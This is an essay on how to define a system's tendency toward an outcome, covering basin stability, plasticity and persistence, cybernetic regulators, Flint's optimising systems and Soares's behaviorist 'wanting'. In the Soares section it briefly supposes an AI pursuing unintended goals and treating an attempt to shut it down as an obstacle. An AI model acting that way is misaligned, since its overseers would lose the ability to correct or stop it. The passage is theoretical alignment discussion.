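# Defining a system's tendency as reaching an outcome across many possible futures

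## What it means to say that a system tends toward an outcome

A system tends toward an outcome if it would bring about that outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. The phrase has this meaning in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how to recognise them, and in parts of the philosophy of biology. Because such a claim is about what would have happened under other conditions, observing the outcome once cannot settle it.

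Two physical examples from Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) show the difference between tending toward an outcome and merely reaching one. A ball placed anywhere in a small valley rolls to the bottom, even if it is knocked sideways halfway down. A billiard ball moving among others on a table also comes to rest somewhere, but if somebody had shifted one ball a few inches while they were all moving, the balls would probably have stopped in quite different places. The ball in the valley is the only one we can say would have stopped in the same place anyway. Even this holds only within limits, since a ball that starts outside the valley rolls somewhere else or does not roll at all.

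Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, traces philosophers' interest in goal-directedness to the 1940s, when thermostats and heat-seeking missiles led them to ask what such devices have in common with a falcon chasing its prey. Some pointed to a pattern of behaviour in which the system reaches the same outcome by different routes (plasticity) and makes up for disturbances along the way (persistence). Nate Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense*, uses nearly the same test for AI systems. An AI "wants" an outcome, in this deliberately thin sense, if it causes the outcome across a wide array of starting setups and despite a wide variety of obstacles. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but we might say so of one that spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples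 and plugged itself in, whatever was going on inside it.

### The general template

Making this exact takes a few terms. An outcome is the state in which things end up. Usually the interesting thing is a set of such states, because "the ball is at the bottom" covers many slightly different positions, and this set is the target set, G. A future is one complete way for things to be set up and to run: a starting point, an environment, and whatever disturbances come along. The range of futures is the collection of them over which one judges success, and the weighting, w, says how much each future counts, with the weights adding up to one. The tendency of a system S toward G is then the weighted share of futures in which S ends in G:

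$$T(S,G)=\sum_{f} w(f)\cdot \mathbf{1}[\,S \text{ ends in } G \text{ in future } f\,]$$

The bracketed term is 1 if the system ends in the target set and 0 otherwise. If chance affects the outcome within a future, the probability of success replaces this term. If there are infinitely many futures, an integral replaces the sum.

Physicists already compute a version of T in which only the starting state varies, called basin stability. An attractor is a set of states into which a system settles, and its basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system gets there. *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (Schultz, Menck and colleagues, 2016) defines an attractor's basin stability as the probability that the system returns to it after a random push, given a distribution of how likely each push is. To estimate it, physicists draw N starting states from the distribution,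 simulate each one until it is clear where it settles, count the M that reach the attractor, and report M/N. The sampling error is √(T(1−T)/N), however many dimensions the system has. *Final state sensitivity and fractal basin boundaries from coupled Chialvo neurons* (2025) applies the measure to a mathematical model of linked nerve cells, using 10,000 starting states, which keeps that error at or below half a percentage point.

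A system's tendency can be well defined even when the outcome of a single run can't be predicted. Schultz and colleagues simulated a driven pendulum whose basins, the sets of starting states that lead to each attractor, have fractal boundaries. Some starting states therefore lie extremely close to others that lead to several different attractors. When they changed the numerical precision of the simulation, some individual runs ended in a different attractor, but the share of 1,000 runs reaching each attractor mostly stayed within the sampling error. The shares were less stable in a second system, whose basins are so finely mixed that every neighbourhood of a point in one contains pieces of the others. There, the estimated shares changed by as much as half.

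The ball and the pendulum are whole systems running by themselves. To study what one part of the world does to the rest, it is useful to separate the two. Alex Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, divides the world into a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for each history of observations, and an environment, which is everything else. At each step the environment produces an observation, the policy gives an action, and the action changes the state of the environment, which produces the next observation. Altair judges success by the underlying state of the environment, which the policy may observe only in part. For the weighting, Altair suggests a probability measure over environments. It can be uniform if there are finitely many environments; otherwise some must get more weight, perhaps those with shorter descriptions.

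The boundary between a system and the rest of the world is partly the observer's choice. In *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, Samengo (2017) describes goal-directed behaviour in similar terms, as many initial states ending in one goal. For example, a football that could start anywhere in the stadium ends up in the net. Samengo argues that the same physical system may or may not display goal-directed behaviour, depending on what the observer defines as the agent.

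If G contains every possible final state, then T is 1 for any system, even a brick. T should therefore be compared with the same share under the default distribution, which gives the probabilities of outcomes if the system were absent or acted at random. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) allows the default to mean either that nobody acts or that the agent takes some default action. A reader objected in the comments that finding the right default is basically the whole problem, which seems only slightly overstated. Experimenters still make the comparison. For example, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) sets 0 at random performance and 1 at the performance an agent could reach with full use of its abilities.

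### An illustration: sixteen cells and two walkers

A small invented example shows the difficulty. A line has 16 cells, numbered 0 to 15. A system starts in one cell and food lies in one cell, possibly the same one. Each pairing of starting cell and food cell is a future, so there are 16 × 16 = 256 futures, each with a weight of 1/256. Each run lasts 15 steps, long enough to cross the line.

The right-mover steps right each turn until it reaches cell 15, where a wall stops it and it stays. The seeker steps one cell toward the food each turn and stops when it reaches the food.

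The seeker ends on the food in all 256 futures. It ends in cell 15 only in the 16 futures where the food is there, one for each starting cell. The right-mover ends in cell 15 in all 256 futures, and it ends on the food only in the same 16.

The default is the result when a pebble sits in the starting cell in place of the walker. The pebble is on the food in 16 futures and in cell 15 in 16 futures. A walker that chose its direction by coin toss at each step, and stayed put when the wall blocked it, would match the pebble on average, because its starting cell is uniformly random and such steps keep its position uniformly random.

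| Target set | Seeker | Right-mover | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the food | 256 of 256 | 16 of 256 | 16 of 256 |
| In cell 15 | 16 of 256 | 256 of 256 | 16 of 256 |

Each walker therefore has a perfect tendency toward its own target, which it reaches at sixteen times the default rate, and it reaches the other's target no more often than a pebble does. The two targets are also the same size. A full description of how a run ends gives the walker's cell and the food's cell, so there are 256 possible final states, and "on the food" and "in cell 15" each cover 16 of them. Nothing in the table supports the view that the seeker has a goal and the right-mover does not, although most people shown the two walkers would say so and may be right.

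A longer line does not break the tie, because which walker scores higher still depends on the goals being counted. *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, a post from the Dovetail Research Fellowship in agent foundations, scores a policy by adding up its chances of success over all starting states and goals, and then examines how fast the total grows as the environment does. The right-mover belongs to the simplest type of policy in that post, which gives the same action whatever the input. If each position of the food counts as a goal, then on a line of n cells the right-mover succeeds in n futures and the seeker in all n², so the gap grows without limit as the line gets longer. If the goal is instead to reach the last cell, the right-mover succeeds in all n² futures and the seeker in n.

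### What the numbers leave open

Whether a system tends toward an outcome depends heavily on which futures count. If an observer has only ever watched lines with the food in cell 15, both walkers end on the food in all 16 such futures, and the observer cannot tell the walkers apart. If the food lies in cell 15 nine times out of ten, the right-mover still ends on it nine times out of ten. Altair gives a less contrived example, in which the range consists of mazes without loops and the rule "stay against the left wall" always reaches the end. That rule is not very agent-like. If the range contains only a single future, every system has a perfect tendency toward whatever it did. *Defining optimization*, a research group's survey of the problem, lists this among the difficult cases, since one can say that any system was optimising for the exact outcome it reached.

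Experimenters deal with this worry by deliberately varying the range. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, on a two-dimensional relative of the line. The model saw all of a square grid with walls and had to move to a goal square one step at a time. There were 300 grids, ten random ones for each combination of five sizes and six wall densities, and the model made ten attempts at each. An attempt succeeded if it reached the goal within one and a half times the length of the shortest path. The researchers also swapped the start and the goal, which leaves the difficulty unchanged, and found no statistically significant difference in the model's behaviour. The right-mover would fail this check, because it reaches food in cell 15 from cell 3, but after a swap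 it starts in cell 15 and stays there. The swap is therefore good evidence that the model doesn't succeed just by habitually moving in one direction, at least on grids that it can see in full.

It is also unclear how T relates to optimisation, which has no accepted formal definition in this field, according to *Defining optimization*. Flint's account, which is close to the template, defines an optimising system as one that evolves from a broad set of configurations to a small target set despite perturbations. The ball in the valley meets this definition. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts instead from the outcome achieved and measures how improbable it would be to do at least as well without any optimisation. An outcome can be very improbable in this sense even if the system has no tendency to reach it. For example, somebody who wins a lottery with one ticket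 has reached a very improbable outcome but has no tendency to win again.

The right-mover and the seeker may not differ in kind. If the right-mover is pushed back to cell 3, it walks to cell 15 again, so it too recovers from some disturbances. If the food is moved in the middle of a run, the seeker turns round and the right-mover carries on, but this doesn't settle the question, because the food was never the right-mover's target. Yudkowsky remarks that if a coin always comes up heads, there is no need to say that it wants to, because "it always comes up heads" already covers the facts. "It always steps right" covers the right-mover just as well, but "it always steps toward the food" covers the seeker and is hardly longer. The seeker's rule is also as built-in and unchanging as the right-mover's. A learner, which would also correct its rule when its steps went wrong, is a better candidate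 for a difference in kind.

Some writers look for the difference in how one predicts the system. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) count a system as goal-directed to the extent that supposing it maximises some utility function, a numerical score over outcomes, helps to predict what it does. Others look at the system's internal structure. Altair's working hypothesis is that an agent contains a model of the world, a way of planning, and a representation of what it values. *Unsuccessful agents* also treats agency as a structure, and accepts that an agent in a hopeless environment is still an agent, even though its T there may be zero. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) likewise proposes tests by intervention, to distinguish systems that only appear to have a goal from those with a mechanism that stores one. In *Goal-Directedness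 is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that a goal has to be an intrinsic property of the agent. On their view, goal-directed behaviour can emerge from the agent's interactions with its environment, without a goal stored inside the agent.

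## The philosophers' version: plasticity and persistence

From the 1940s to the 1970s, several scientists and philosophers tried to say what makes a system goal-directed without assuming any purposes. The philosopher Ernest Nagel called this the system-property theory, since on this view goal-directedness is a property a system has because of how its parts are organised. Roughly, a system is directed toward an outcome if its behaviour is plastic and persistent with respect to that outcome.

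The system-property theory accounts for goals without requiring later events to cause earlier ones. Saying that the kidneys remove water in order to keep the blood at the right concentration seems to explain the removal by its own later effect. On this theory, the kidneys' present organisation determines how they would respond if the blood became too watery, and the statement about their goal is a short description of a pattern of these responses. The theory also applies to a missile, which has no desires, and anybody can test a claim about a system's goal by disturbing the system and watching what happens.

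### The two marks, exactly

In Tugby's definitions, a system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. It is persistent if it responds to any disturbance within a certain range, inside or outside the system, with compensating changes that keep it on course for the outcome. A disturbance is something that would have prevented the outcome if the system had not compensated. As the theory requires, none of these definitions mentions a goal or a purpose.

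Body temperature shows both plasticity and persistence. A person's core temperature stays near 37°C in a cold bedroom and on a hot beach, so the body is plastic with respect to that temperature. To see persistence, suppose a person at rest produces and loses 100 watts of heat, and a cold wind then raises the loss to 160 watts. The body would cool if nothing else changed. But shivering raises production to, say, 130 watts, and narrower blood vessels in the skin reduce the loss to 130, so the temperature holds.

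Persistence requires more than a high value of T, the weighted share of futures in which a system reaches the target set. A deep wine cellar stays at about 12°C through heatwaves and frosts, so its T is close to 1 over a wide range of weather. Yet the cellar makes no compensating changes, and by the definition above the weather isn't a disturbance to it, since the weather would not have prevented the outcome. The Nature Institute's *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* gives the biologist E. S. Russell's rule that in goal-directed activity "the end-state is more constant than the method of reaching it". The cellar doesn't fit this rule, because its method is as constant as its end-state.

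### From torpedoes to steam engines

The theory's first well-known form came out of the Second World War. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow had tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was unsuccessful, but Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the work led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of systems that reduce the gap between the current state and some other state.

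Wiener and Bigelow published the idea with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). The paper classifies behaviour by looking only at how an object's output relates to its input, and leaves aside what the object is made of. It calls behaviour purposeful if one can interpret that behaviour as directed to a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with some other object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target meets this definition, but a clock does not, even though somebody designed it for a purpose, because it has no final condition to move toward.

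They admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague, and they used negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls the behaviour, to be more precise. They called only behaviour controlled in this way "teleological". A snake's strike at a frog is therefore purposeful but not teleological when it is too fast for the snake to correct its aim.

Feedback doesn't guarantee success. Suppose that a torpedo is x degrees off course and that each correction turns it back by k times the error, so that the next error is (1 − k)x. With k = 0.5, an error of 10 degrees shrinks to 5 and then to 2.5. With k = 2.5, the same error becomes −15 and then 22.5, and the swings keep growing until the torpedo misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe such a machine and compare it to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands shake more and more as they bring a glass of water to their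 mouths. The error controls the torpedo's behaviour at both values of k, but the torpedo tends to hit its target only with k = 0.5.

Gerd Sommerhoff (1950) offered a more general idea, directive correlation, which says nothing about mechanism. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, restate it with five sets: all the outcomes that might occur, the good outcomes G among them, the responses of the regulator, the events in the rest of the system, and the disturbances D that start everything off. Sommerhoff called this last item the coenetic variable. Their example is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. D includes the angle of the bird's flight, the wind, the light and the hunter's posture. For each disturbance d, let e(d) be what happens in the bird and the gun, r(d) what happens in the hunter's brain, and z the outcome of the two together. The hunter is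 a good regulator if and only if

$$z\big(e(d),\,r(d)\big)\in G \quad \text{for every } d \text{ in } D.$$

In the terms used earlier, D is the range of futures and the condition demands that T equal 1 over the whole of it.

As it stands, the condition is too easy to meet. If somebody tied the pheasant to the muzzle of the gun, every hunter who fired would hit it and count as a perfect regulator. The word "correlation" suggests also requiring the response to fit the disturbance, so that at least sometimes the response to one disturbance would have failed under another. With this requirement, directive correlation separates the right-mover from the seeker, which T alone could not do. The seeker's moves toward food in cell 3 would miss food in cell 9. The right-mover attempts the same 15 steps to the right in every future, so exchanging its responses between futures makes no difference. This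 separation depends on where one draws the system's boundary. If the wall is part of the right-mover, its response is the steps it completes, which are 12 from cell 3 and 5 from cell 10. Exchanging those responses would leave it short of cell 15 or send it through the wall.

Sommerhoff's scheme also shows that feedback from error is only one way to be persistent. In Conant and Ashby's example, a cow's brain has a centre that makes the body produce more heat when the blood cools. But when ice-cold air is blown past the cow, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because the skin has already sensed the cold and the nervous system has reacted. The error-driven reflex is a backup, and Conant and Ashby consider it the inferior method because a regulator that waits for errors can never remove all of them.

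R. B. Braithwaite (1953) called the set of conditions under which a system reaches its goal its variancy. T is the total weight of the variancy. A system with only one condition in its variancy isn't plastic, and a larger variancy makes a system more plastic. Knowing the variancy lets someone predict the outcome without knowing the route. Somebody who expects conditions to stay within a falcon's variancy can predict that it will catch the pigeon without knowing which way either bird will turn. Using the concept doesn't require accepting Braithwaite's philosophy. Kodaj, in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, uses Braithwaite's notion of plasticity to define a kind of teleology that most physicalists would say does not exist.

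Nagel (1961) moved the analysis to the system's parts. As Tugby explains in *Teleology*, the analysis starts with a system in its goal state G and the parts whose states matter for keeping it there. A primary variation is a change in one part that would take the system out of G if the other parts stayed as they were. The system is "directively organised" toward G if, after any primary variation within some range, the parts change so that the system is later in G or on its way there. Nagel's favourite example was the water in human blood, which stays at about 90% because the kidneys remove water, the muscles release it, and both rates change when the concentration drifts. Nagel thought that describing this as a goal or as a mechanism differs only in emphasis, since the first description starts from the end point and the second from the conditions that lead to it.

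Nagel declined to set how many variations a system must cope with, and instead let directive organisation come in degrees, with a wider range of variations meaning a higher degree. This lets us compare two systems when one's range contains the other's. But a polar bear copes with more cold than a camel and less heat, so neither range contains the other. Ranking them requires deciding how much each temperature counts, and Nagel's analysis doesn't include such a weighting.

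### Why history and designers do not count

Many philosophers of biology hold that a system's goals depend on its history. On their view, the goal of a heart is to beat because natural selection kept hearts that beat. System-property theorists treat goal-directedness as a current property of the system. They accept that selection explains how falcons came to be organised as they are, and that design by engineers explains the same for missiles, but they hold that a system with the same organisation would have the same goal even if it had come about by accident.

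They have another reason to leave out designers. An intention is already directed at a goal, so, as Tugby points out, grounding a missile's goal in its designer's intentions explains one purpose by another. Designers can also be wrong about what they have made. Rosenblueth and Wiener observed in 1950 that a weapon might be organised to kill people its designer never meant to harm. The charge of circularity does not apply to natural selection, which has no intentions, so the argument against grounding goals in selection has to rely on the imagined accident. People's intuitions about such accidents vary, and I doubt the example settles much by itself.

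A better argument for distinguishing a goal from a function comes from freshwater plankton, which change their depth during the day. Larry Wright argued in 1973 that the goal of this movement is to keep the light around them constant, as experiments with artificial lamps can show, while its function is to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, says the benefit is more likely something like avoiding predators, but agrees that goal and function can differ in this way. Moving a lamp reveals what the plankton track, but not why tracking it helped their ancestors survive.

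The biologist Ernst Mayr disagreed with Nagel about which of these matters for goals. For Mayr, a process is goal-directed if an evolved program, chiefly a genetic one, guides it to an end point. Nagel replied that some programmed processes, such as the knee reflex, have no goal, and that we recognise goal-directed processes without ever seeing the program. Okasha finds the second reply unconvincing because it confuses how we can tell that a process is goal-directed with what makes it so. That seems right, but it also raises a problem for Nagel's own account, because plasticity and persistence might be excellent evidence that a system is goal-directed without being what makes it goal-directed.

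### The ball in the bowl

A ball in a bowl, like the ball in Flint's valley, seems to be plastic and persistent, and so does a pendulum that returns to rest after a gust of wind. Flint's definition includes such systems, but Nagel thought that if they counted as goal-directed, nearly every process that restores an equilibrium would too, and the term would no longer distinguish some things from others.

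Nagel's remedy, adapted from Sommerhoff, was to require that the variables governing the system be independent, or "orthogonal". Within limits, any value of one must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. A pendulum seems to fail this requirement because its angle fixes the force pulling it back. When a bob of mass m hangs at an angle θ from the vertical, gravity pulls it back along its arc with a force of mg sin θ, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The Watt governor, by contrast, is a pair of spinning weights that swing outward as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce the supply of steam. If an engineer unhooks the governor from the engine, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the weights, because it is the machine that links the two, not the laws of nature alone.

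Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, asks which variables must be independent for a system to count as goal-directed, and finds no answer that works. If any two will do, a pendulum on a rubber band counts, because temperature changes the band's length and is independent of gravity. If the system needs two independent restoring forces, a steel bob swinging above a magnet counts. Requiring those forces to be coordinated would exclude Nagel's own example, since the kidneys and the muscles each respond to the blood and not to each other. The restoring forces can't be independent of the disturbing forces either, because in any regulator that works well, the restoring forces must match the disturbing ones.

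Nagel saw this last problem, and in 1977 he revised the condition so that the disturbing and restoring variables must be independent apart from the balance that the system itself brings about. The governor meets this revised condition. Bedau replies that the bowl does too, because if we shatter the bowl, displacing the ball no longer produces a force that brings it back. I think his objection survives even if smashing a bowl is unlike unhooking a governor, in that smashing removes one of the variables while unhooking leaves both free to vary. We can change the bowl's shape instead. A steeper bowl gives a stronger force at the same displacement and a shallower one gives a weaker force, so the relation between force and displacement depends on the bowl's shape as well as on the laws of motion, just as the relation between the governor's variables depends on its linkage.

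Adding complexity doesn't help either. Bedau imagines a pendulum whose length depends, through some contraption, on the number of vehicles crossing the Golden Gate Bridge. This pendulum seems no more goal-directed than an ordinary one.

Another solution is to require negative feedback, which Tugby notes would exclude both pendulums and balls in bowls. It would also exclude the snake's strike, and the cow's response to cold air until the reserve reflex came into play. Bedau instead proposes that the behaviour must be of value to something. If the ball and bowl were an animal's organ of balance, they would be part of a goal-directed system, even though the ball would move just as before. This gives the verdicts most people want, but it has a serious drawback. Bedau concedes that the value need not be real, since it can be enough that a suitable person believed in it or intended it, so whether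 a system is goal-directed can again depend on its designers.

The simplest answer is to accept that a ball in a bowl is goal-directed. Nagel held that directive organisation comes in degrees, and more recently Gunnar Babcock and Daniel McShea have developed that idea. The ball would then be goal-directed to a very low degree, since it returns to the bottom after only a narrow range of disturbances. Nagel's worry that the concept would apply to nearly everything becomes much less serious, because a quantity such as temperature can be informative even if everything has some of it. The drawback is that this answer leaves no sharp line between the ball and the falcon.

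### Recent amendments

Whether we should want a sharp line between goal-directed processes and others depends on whether nature contains one. In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh introduced the word "teleonomy" for the goal-directedness of organisms, to separate it from the discredited idea that evolution itself follows a plan. Okasha points out that Mayr and Nagel both assumed they knew which processes were goal-directed, and tested their definitions against those judgments. Yet "goal-directed" is not a technical term in biology, and general biological writing seldom uses it. If that is right, the intuition that a pendulum has no goal is weaker evidence than participants in the dispute over independence assumed.

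Tugby moves further from Nagel. Partly because systems can have goals they never reach, he explores the possibility that goal-directedness is a real and irreducible power of certain complex systems. Plastic and persistent behaviour would still be a sign of a goal, but we would give up trying to explain purpose without assuming it.

In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) keep more of Nagel's account. They start from his statement that when we say part of a system has a function, we presuppose that the system is directed to some goal to which the function contributes. They add that the system must act on something in its environment, and that its actions can be correct or mistaken. A mistaken action might be too early, too late, too weak, or aimed at the wrong thing. Their main case is blood clotting. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, cannot detect an injury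 itself. They respond to a repeated sequence of three amino acids in collagen, a protein they reliably meet when a blood vessel tears. Hill and colleagues call such a signal a marker.

Markers give some content to the phrase "within a certain range" in the definition of persistence. Clotting has a strong tendency to close wounds across the futures in which the marker and the wound occur together. When the marker occurs without a wound, an unnecessary clot may form, and clots in the wrong place block arteries. The amendment also excludes the ball in the bowl, because the ball cannot reach the bottom too early. But the amendment relies on what the organism requires, and Nagel would have wanted an account of requirement that did not already contain a goal. Hill and colleagues answer that biologists can observe and test whether an action meets such a standard, and that the standard implies nothing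 about intentions or consciousness.

They also insist on describing goal-directed behaviour before deciding what produces it. A bird might build its nest by a fixed series of movements, by simple rules that respond to the state of the nest, or by memory and learning. They argue that a definition requiring one of these mechanisms would prejudge a question biologists should settle by experiment.

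## Optimising systems: target sets and basins of attraction

Flint's definition of an optimising system, like the system-property theory, describes a pattern in a system's behaviour without specifying what produces it. But it includes the ball in the bowl, which Nagel worked hard to exclude. It also applies to a whole closed system, whereas Sommerhoff distinguished a regulator from the events it has to deal with.

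*The ground of optimization* defines an optimising system using four concepts. The configuration space is the set of all the ways the system could be arranged. The target set is a small set of configurations in which the system tends to end up, and the basin of attraction is the larger set from which it tends to get there. A perturbation is a change to the configuration while the system is running. An optimising system evolves toward the target set from anywhere in the basin, and continues to do so after perturbations. It must recover from some kinds of perturbation but need not recover from all. A satellite is not an optimising system, because if something pushes it into a new orbit, it stays there.

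### A program that recovers from interference

Flint's first example is a short program that computes √2 by gradient descent, a method that repeatedly moves an estimate downhill on a curve. The curve is (x² − 2)², which touches zero at √2 and −√2 and is positive everywhere else. Its slope at x is 4x(x² − 2). At each step the program subtracts a thousandth of the slope from its estimate:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x - 0.004\,x\,(x^2-2)$$

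The program starts at 1 and moves to 1.004 on its first step. Each step removes about 1.6% of the remaining error when the program is close to √2. After roughly 1,300 steps, the slope falls below a hundred-millionth and the program stops.

Suppose somebody pauses the program halfway and overwrites the estimate with 3. The next step gives 2.916, the following steps bring it down further, and the program finishes later than it would have, but with the same answer to within about a billionth. Most programs don't recover like this. If somebody overwrote a variable that a web server was using, the server would probably crash or return something wrong.

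The basin of √2 is roughly the positive numbers below 15.9, with some thin bands further out. This is smaller than the basin Flint gives, which includes every number the computer can represent. If the new estimate is −3, the program finishes at −√2. If it is 0, the program stops at once, because the curve is flat there. If it is 20, the first step overshoots to about −11.8, and the program then finishes at −√2. Beyond about 22.4, each step overshoots by more than the last and the estimate diverges. Putting both roots in the target set would enlarge the basin, but it would still be bounded. This is consistent with the definition, since Flint says that all basins are finite, but it shows how easy it is to overestimate one.

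### A ball, a robot and three measures

The ball in the valley still reaches the bottom if somebody moves it or changes its speed, but not if somebody puts a fence across the slope. Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. The target set is the same and the ball can start in the same places, but a fence no longer stops it because the robot can lift it over. Flint concludes that optimisation comes in degrees, with a series of possible systems between the ball alone and the ball with a capable robot.

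The robot also makes the system fragile in new ways. Changing one bit of its memory might disable it or reverse a calculation, so that the robot carries the ball to the highest point in the valley instead of the lowest. Few changes that small would stop a ball from rolling downhill by itself.

Flint uses three measures to compare such systems:

- **Robustness** is how many kinds of perturbation the system can absorb, and how large they can be. A self-driving car can recover from being in a different place on the road, but probably not from changes to critical parts of its computer's memory.
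- **Duality** is how far one can divide the system into an engine that does the optimising and an object that the engine optimises. The robot and the ball divide easily.
- **Retargetability** is whether a microscopic change could give the system a different target set and leave it just as robust. A few altered memory cells could make the robot take the ball somewhere else, but making the ball settle somewhere else by itself would require earthmoving.

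Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar (2021), in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, define robustness and retargetability exactly for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead, in which a fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its neighbours. A pattern p is robust for a set of boards P, within a set of surroundings C, if and only if placing p in any member of C starts a run that reaches P. In this report's terms, T is 1 over the whole of C. Their counterpart to the ball in the valley is an "eater", a pattern that absorbs small moving patterns called gliders and ends up alone on the board.

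They suspect that robustness and retargetability conflict. A pattern that works as a general-purpose computer is easy to retarget, because changing its input changes what it computes. For the same reason, it isn't robust to surroundings that might change its input. Flint's robot has this problem too, since the changes its owner would make to give it a new goal could also happen by accident.

### Why engine and object are one system

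Flint analyses the ball and the robot together partly because many optimising systems have no separate engine. A tree cut at the base of its trunk can sprout a new trunk and grow again, but no single part of the tree makes the rest regrow. Its DNA is not a separate engine, because damage to the DNA in a few cells hardly affects the tree's growth, and DNA can do nothing without the machinery of the cell around it.

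The other reason is that looking for an engine can lead to questions that have no answer. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, had criticised definitions that say a system optimises any quantity that would be much lower if the system were absent or behaved randomly. Under such a definition, your liver optimises your bank balance, because you would earn no money without it. Flint replies that a person trying to make money, together with the rest of the economy, is an optimising system. Asking whether the liver is doing the optimising is like asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting.

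This avoids the absurd conclusion but has drawbacks. Filan answered that a liver clearly does optimise for something, such as keeping certain conditions in the body stable, and that the only puzzle was why it doesn't count as optimising for income. Anyone who wants to know which component of a machine to switch off also needs to know what the individual parts optimise for.

Filan's other example is a bottle cap, which is only a rigid object that somebody designed to keep water in. With the cap on, water stays in the bottle through many knocks and warm days that would otherwise spill or evaporate it. The water's tendency to stay there is therefore strong and far above the default, so comparing T with a default does not exclude the cap.

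Flint excludes the capped bottle of water because its basin and target set are the same set of configurations, those with the water inside the bottle. The system stays where it is, like a rock on a beach, rather than evolving from a larger set into a smaller one. If a water molecule does get out, the cap does nothing to bring it back.

Flint's conclusion about the bottle cap holds even if we enlarge the basin to include water outside the bottle, because that water has no tendency to go in. A lobster pot, by contrast, has a funnel-shaped entrance that makes it easy to enter and hard to leave. Lobsters that start in many places nearby tend to end up inside, and if a diver takes one out and puts it down next to the pot, it may well go in again. The pot, the bait and the lobsters therefore make up an optimising system, though not a very robust one, whereas lobsters in a tank with a lid do not.

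The requirement excludes some systems we might want to include. One example would be a very capable AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set exactly as it is, and which drops that goal once anyone moves a piece. It might work hard to stop people reaching the board, but its target set would be the same as its basin, so it would fail the requirement for the same reason as the bottle cap.

Filan later found cases of the opposite error. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* adapts a thought experiment that philosophers use against the principle that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided doing. Suppose that a heater keeps a house at 20°C and a spare would take over if it failed. Removing the first heater wouldn't change the temperature, so a definition that compares the outcome with what would happen without that heater implies that it isn't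 optimising for anything, even though it provides all the heat. Flint's definition avoids this problem because the system is the whole house, with both heaters.

### The right-mover qualifies

The right-mover and its line are an optimising system by this definition. The configuration space is the 16 cells, the basin is all of them, and the target set is cell 15, where the right-mover returns after a push. The seeker also qualifies, with "on the food" as its target set, so the definition does not distinguish the two.

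The right-mover's tendency toward cell 15 depends on the wall. Suppose we extend the line to 20 cells, put the wall just past cell 19, and let each run last 19 steps. From each of the original 16 starting cells, the right-mover now ends in cell 19, so its T toward cell 15 falls from 1 to 0. If the wall is equally likely to stand just past cell 15, 16, 17, 18 or 19, T toward cell 15 is one fifth, while T toward "the cell next to the wall" is still 1. Varying only the starting cell would not have shown which of these two outcomes better describes the tendency.

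Moving the wall also retargets the right-mover. If the wall moves by one cell, the smallest change this world allows, the right-mover's stopping place moves by one cell. Moving the food by one cell does the same to the seeker. So retargetability doesn't distinguish the walkers either, at least if we judge them by where they stop.

### Wanting "in the behaviorist sense"

Nate Soares's definition of wanting, in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, applies much the same idea to AI. The starting setups correspond to Flint's basin of attraction, the obstacles to perturbations, and the outcome to the target set. An ordinary blender has a tiny basin for blended apples, because somebody has to put apples in it and plug it in. The blender that crawls to the pantry has a much larger basin, so it becomes natural to say that it wants to blend apples.

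A chess program is a more realistic example. If it wins however its opponent moves, it reliably steers the board into positions where the opponent is checkmated. The opponent's possible moves make up the range of futures. Soares therefore says that such a program already shows some wanting of this kind, and treats its difference from an AI that pursues goals in the wider world as one of degree.

Unlike Flint, Soares attributes the tendency to one part of the system, the AI. This lets us ask what the same AI would do in other surroundings, which we want to know before using it. It also brings back the problem of deciding how much of the result is due to the AI.

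Soares adds that an AI needn't want, in this sense, the things its developers trained it to pursue. An alien watching early humans might have concluded that they wanted to pass on as many of their genes as possible. The invention of birth control showed that they had wanted other things, such as good meals and friends, which until then had gone along with passing on genes. An AI that overcomes obstacles to an unintended target might treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

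According to a critical review of Soares's post, an AI could have several wants at once. It might want to finish a project but want more strongly to act with integrity. Its T toward finishing the project would then be high in futures where an honest route existed and low in others, so a strong tendency in most circumstances would not imply that the AI would do anything to finish the project. Soares also holds that AIs good at long tasks will want things in this sense, which Paul Christiano disputes.

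### Is this just an attractor?

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, raises several objections in a review of *The ground of optimization*. One is that the definition isn't especially new, because it amounts to the definition of an attractor. Flint acknowledges the connection but wonders whether the theory of attractors covers systems that settle in some respects and not in others. Kosoy answers that it does, and that this is entirely standard.

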